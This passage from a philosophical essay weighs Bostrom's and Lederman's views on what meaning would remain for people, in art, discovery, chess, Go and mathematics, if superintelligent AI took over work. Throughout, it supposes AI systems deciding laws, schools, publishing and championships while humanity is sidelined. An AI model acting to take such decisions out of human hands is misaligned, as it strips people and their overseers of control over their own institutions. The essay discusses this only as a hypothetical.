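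This depends on private life staying in human hands, and Bostrom doesn't take that for granted. Lederman reports his suggestion that loving parents might let machines raise their children, since machines would never snap at them. In the interview, Bostrom also wonders whether our distaste for AI companions is just an older generation's prejudice. If children learned to talk mostly from machines, they would learn family customs from machines too, or not at all. Lederman answers that much of caring for one another is small-scale, and that its value might outweigh our doing it worse than a robot would. That seems right about bedtime stories, because a child can want her father to read to her even if a machine would read better.

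Bostrom's optimism also concerns a future in which people have more left to decide than a sidelined humanity would. In an interview, Spencer Greenberg asks him to assume that AI remains reasonably under human control. Astral Codex Ten notes that Bostrom barely touches on politics, which might be another source of meaning. People in his utopia would still have to argue about whether to allow mountaineering zones where nobody rescues a climber who falls, whereas AI systems would settle that question if humanity were sidelined.

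### Art by human hands

Bostrom thinks the significance of a work of art often depends on who made it, why, and how. Greenberg mentions a wedding speech. A guest who had an AI write his speech might get more laughs, but the couple could fairly feel that he hadn't done what they asked.

Lederman expects that no human would be among the great writers or sculptors in a future with superintelligent AI. He thinks people could enjoy the machines' work and value their own efforts for other reasons. One reader of his essay objected that we watch a high jumper to see a human jump, but with art we care about the finished work.

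Someone who wants a thriller for a train journey may not mind who wrote it. But a love song loses something if the singer has never met anyone, and parents treasure their children's drawings even when they are bad. Human art would probably survive best where the audience knows the artist, as most audiences for music did before recording.

A living novelist may care most about whether later writers respond to her work. If AI made the decisions, a later novelist could still retell her book from a minor character's side. Even with only forty readers, that would continue her work in a way that selling a million copies might not. She would lose her influence over what schools taught and publishers promoted, since AI would decide both. A theatre director or an architect would lose much more, because neither can work without institutions.

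### The end of discovery and needed work

Lederman's essay is about his own dread. About once a week since the release of ChatGPT, he has found himself staring into space at the thought that everyone will lose their job. He grew up admiring polar explorers and scientists, and he compares the present to the last days of the race to the South Pole, before engines replaced skis and dogs. Only one person can be first to find something out, so if AI systems find out everything first, nobody else can live a life of discovery.

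Lederman then rejects the gloomiest conclusion. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we would not think Fleming's life had gone any worse, because he would still have saved just as many people. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters for what it brings about, including the understanding and joy it gives.

The example works because the alien never told anyone, so people still needed Fleming to discover penicillin. If every chemist's shop had already stocked it, he could still have had the joy of working it out for himself, but nobody would have lived longer as a result. Lederman's example is therefore better at showing that being first doesn't matter than at showing that later scientists would lose little.

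He thinks that service, by which he means work that meets other people's significant needs, is good in itself, and he accepts that losing it would be a real loss. But he rejects the view of "hardline pessimists" that nothing could make up for it. He thinks it narcissistic to regret the end of other people's diseases because you can no longer be the hero. In his view, love, friendship, new works of art and projects chosen for their own sake could more than compensate. He also thinks that no machine could form a person's character for them.

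He compares the remaining grief to what older people in Val Camonica feel about their dialects. They would not go back fifty years, when meals were less certain, but they have lost something worth mourning. He expects younger people to adapt, and suspects that he and others like him are out of date and that a later culture will rightly revise their values.

That is comforting about our successors' lives, but less so about present projects. If later people are happy with games and gardening because they no longer care about finding things out, a person who devoted her life to inquiry will have no human successors in it. Earlier generations changed their values too, but they did so while they could still act on the old ones. When people stop wanting something because they can't have it, it isn't clear that they have outgrown it.

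One of Lederman's fears is more about understanding than work. Like the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter, he fears that a gentle superintelligence might be as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. He calls his own field a backwater, but he can follow enough of what the leading figures do to feel part of a joint effort. If the great-granddaughter could read the AI systems' papers on cancer, she could teach them, argue about them, and see what they owed to the notebooks. If she couldn't, she would just take the pills. Most people can't follow today's cancer research either, but they could talk to someone who can.

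### Chess, Go and mathematics

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and machines can now beat any human player. Yet Lederman observes that chess has never been more popular. Chess.com, the largest chess website, announced in December 2022 that it had passed 100 million members. Many of those accounts are idle, and the pandemic and a television series about a chess prodigy had brought in many newcomers, but unbeatable machines plainly haven't put people off. Chess seems to support Danaher's reply to Yorke, since stronger machines have not made the game too easy for human beings.

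The reader of Lederman's essay who contrasted art with the high jump thinks computers have still harmed chess. He complains that they have made the world championship largely a matter of technical preparation, and says this is why people have taken up Fischer Random, in which the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order. If he is right, players changed their game in response to what computers were doing to it.

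Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, reacted differently. He lost to Google's program AlphaGo by four games to one in 2016 and retired in 2019. Lederman quotes him explaining that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He also said that losing to AI had, in a sense, meant the collapse of his entire world.

Lee's reason doesn't apply to most players. A man who plays Go in the park on Sundays has always known that thousands of people could beat him. Lee had devoted his life to being the best, and a machine can take that away without affecting casual players. Scheffler's idea of a bubble hardly fits Lee, because what happened on the board mattered to him outside the game. So games may survive very well as pastimes but lose some of their most serious players. If the same happened in research, amateurs might continue, but the people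 who now devote their lives to it might quit.

Mathematics is a closer parallel to the scientist's work, and machines have already taken over part of it. In 1873, William Shanks published 707 digits of pi that he had calculated by hand, but he had gone wrong at around the 527th. He later spent years on a table of the reciprocals of prime numbers, which a machine could have produced in a day by the 1940s. Lederman feels sad about Shanks but doesn't grieve for calculation by hand. Mathematicians lost a chore and kept the parts they cared about more, such as choosing problems and finding proofs.

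AI could now take over those parts too. According to Lederman, Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, expected AI to be a copilot for working mathematicians within two years, and imagined machines eventually proving thousands of theorems at once. Akshay Venkatesh, who won the medal in 2018, wrote that mechanizing thought "will alter our understanding of what mathematics is". Lederman takes him to suggest that mathematicians might come to care less about answers and more about human understanding. Both men made these remarks before autumn 2026, when AI systems began to produce research results in large numbers, so the remarks are expert guesses about how the profession would respond.

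If mathematicians did come to see their subject that way, the woman who proved a lemma could still have human heirs in the people who worked through an AI system's proof of the famous conjecture until they understood it. That might well satisfy her if she had wanted human beings to see why the conjecture was true, but it would satisfy her less if she had hoped they would also ask their own questions and have the profession take them seriously.

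But none of these cases closely resembles a sidelined humanity. Chess players go home to a world in which people pass the laws, run the schools and decide what to do about AI. Their game can be a rest from all that, as Scheffler says games are. Lee could still vote after he lost his place at the top of Go. So we can learn little about a life of only leisure from an office worker who enjoys chess in the evening.

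People have also protected these pursuits by making decisions about them. Tournament organisers ban computer help and punish players who use it, so that the contest stays between humans. If humans were sidelined, anyone could still play at home by whatever rules they liked, but AI systems would decide how championships were run. Similarly, each mathematician could still choose to value understanding over answers, but mathematicians could not decide that universities should keep training people to prove theorems.
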